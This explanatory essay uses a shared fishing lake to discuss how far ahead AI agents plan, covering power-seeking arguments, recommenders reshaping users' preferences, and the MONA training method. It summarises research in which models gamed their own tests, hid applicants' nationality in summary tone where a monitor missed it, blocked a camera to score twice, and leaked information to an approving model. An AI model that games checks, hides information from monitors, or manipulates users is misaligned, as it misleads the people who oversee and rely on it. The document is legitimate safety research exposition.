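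*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) generalizes this argument and concludes that a misaligned agent has a strong incentive to remove human control if it is patient enough or the risk of shutdown is large enough. This conclusion applies to agents with no built-in aversion to gaining power at people's expense, so it doesn't show that every patient agent is dangerous.

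*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that no suitable notion of power can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations we can't predict which option an agent will choose from its tendency to seek power. The tendency is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of gaining nearly absolute power. For an agent managing one crew's nets, the more realistic worry is that it would drive out a rival crew.

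### Changing the people it serves

An agent can also earn more by changing what people want. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first. The first exposure gets a reward of −100. It also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, influencing Bob loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. With an endless series of steps, it pays whenever

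$$100\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>100, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma>\tfrac12$$

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where influence changes a person's preferences permanently. If the changed person would give a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the gain continues after the one-time loss from making the change.

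A short horizon would protect Bob, but it could expose another user to clickbait. In an invented example, clickbait gives the system a reward of 3 now instead of 2, but the disappointed user then gives 1 per step instead of 2. Avoiding clickbait gives a higher total reward only if γ is above 1/2. If the same system serves both people, it uses clickbait when γ is below 1/2 and spreads conspiracy theories when it is above 1/2. With other numbers, there might be a range of γ in which it does neither, but Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

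### Myopia that fails

Even a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next reward by 1. A truly myopic agent should therefore defect. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it means the agent is giving up reward now to change its future situation, as a recommender might do by changing its users.

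Simple learners with a discount factor of 0 defected, as intended. But when the researchers trained many such learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, the result was often cooperators. Although each learner ignored the future, the selection process favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

Q-learning failed in three of five runs without any such selection, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the agents usually repeated their last action, they mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was.

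Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and how often they returned. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change them. But it suggests a risk for companies that train a system on single clicks and then keep whichever version retains the most users after a month. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma test but didn't work well for the recommender.

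### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

If training ignores later rewards, an agent still needs some way to learn which actions are useful in the long run. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose getting this information from an overseer. The name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward.
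2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help later, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. Training reinforces the action according to the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, and ignores all later rewards.

With a discount factor of 0.9, mutual restraint on the lake with the fragile stock was worth 30, of which 3 came this season and 27 later. If the other crew shows restraint, the overseer can therefore give an approval bonus of 27 for restraint and none for overfishing. A myopic agent then compares 30 for restraint with 4 for overfishing and chooses restraint. The overseer's estimate needn't be accurate, since any bonus above 1 leads to the same choice.

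MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less training reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

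In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities. A monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

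In the third case, an agent on a small grid could block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. The agent was more likely to do this when it looked further ahead. Looking fewer steps ahead prevented the behavior, but if the overseer's approval was inaccurate, the agent needed to look several steps ahead to do the task well.

### Limits of MONA and a 2026 follow-up

MONA works only if approval depends on the overseer's prediction rather than on the actual result. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the agent learned to pass applicants' nationalities to that model, and reward hacking returned.

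The method also doesn't prevent harmful single actions, such as flattering a user, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. The agent may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

People can't judge every action of a large system, so a practical version would probably need a trained model to give approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the camera task:

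| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that the original researchers released, not new full-length runs. The learned approval looks safe, but the agent mostly failed to do anything useful, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. More training might have produced a useful agent or brought the cheating back.

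The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a way to address deception by AI agents. But none of MONA's three original test settings was a social dilemma with several independent players. If the agent fished a shared lake, the overseer would also have to predict how other crews will respond. Training doesn't reward a myopic agent for a partner's later goodwill, so the agent will learn to reciprocate only if the overseer approves of reciprocating.

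### Who should do the looking ahead

The arguments for long and short horizons conflict less than they seem to, because how far ahead an agent looks is separate from its objective. An agent that maximizes its own catch over 50 years might preserve the fish stock and drive out the other crews, but it would have no such reason to drive them out if it maximized everybody's catch over the same period.

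Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a long-term objective of this second sort. Their agent would try to increase people's ability to pursue a wide range of goals, with extra weight on avoiding inequality and risk. They suggest maximizing this objective only "softly", and cautiously conclude that doing so might be safer than maximizing people's utility directly. With this objective, a long horizon would give the agent a reason to preserve people's options. But if the measure of human power is wrong, a more far-sighted agent has more ways to exploit the error.

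The agent doesn't have to supply the long-term judgement itself:

| Who or what looks ahead | Example on the lake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It learns from many simulated decades of fishing | It may find harmful plans that nobody foresaw |
| An overseer | A biologist scores each fishing plan before seeing the catch | The biologist may be wrong, or the agent may mislead them |
| Rules | The crews set a yearly quota | The quota may not suit an unusual year, and somebody has to enforce it |

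When people understand the resource well, a short-sighted agent under a good quota may be enough. When they don't, a far-sighted model could forecast the stock while people decide how to respond. Letting a far-sighted agent act on its own plans is hardest to justify when mistakes are permanent and nobody can check the plans.

Neither an overseer nor a short horizon protects outsiders from the agent's owner. If a crew's overseer approves of blocking a rival's harbour, a MONA agent will learn to block it.

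### Whose patience

A user may be less patient than the agent's designers would like. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the assistant always follows her first wishes, it will refuse even if she has changed her mind. If it maximizes her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to talk her out of caring about her health.

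Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases and find problems with all of them. One objective allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person, before or after the influence, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it can also rule out almost any other influence, because one version of a person can veto a change that all the others welcome.

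When a choice mainly affects the user, a reasonable default is for the agent to explain the delayed downsides and then follow the user's current choice. The explanation matters because a user who seems impatient may have misunderstood the choice, as the students with the two buttons may have. If Alice wants a stricter assistant, she can decide in advance how hard its rules should be to override.

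The user's patience shouldn't alone determine how far ahead an AI agent looks when other people would be harmed by the choice. Suppose two fishing crews could each give up a payoff of 3 this season to let the stock recover, and each would then gain 1 in every later season. The later gains are worth 9 now to a crew with a discount factor of 0.9 but only 1.5 to a crew with a discount factor of 0.6, so only the first crew wants to stop fishing.

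An agent could average the weights the two crews place on future seasons, but its plans would then be inconsistent. It would refuse to give up 1 fish now for 1.25 next season, because the average weight on next season is 0.75 and 1.25 × 0.75 is less than 1. Yet it would plan to make the same exchange ten seasons from now, because the patient crew's weights make up most of the average that far ahead, and it would then refuse when that season arrived.

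The crews can avoid this by bargaining. The patient crew gains 6 overall from the recovery and the impatient crew loses 1.5, so both are better off if the patient crew pays the other between 1.5 and 6. An agent could help them find such a deal without deciding how patient they should be. But people who will depend on the lake in 50 years can't take part in the bargain, so somebody would have to represent them or set a minimum stock that the crews can't trade away.
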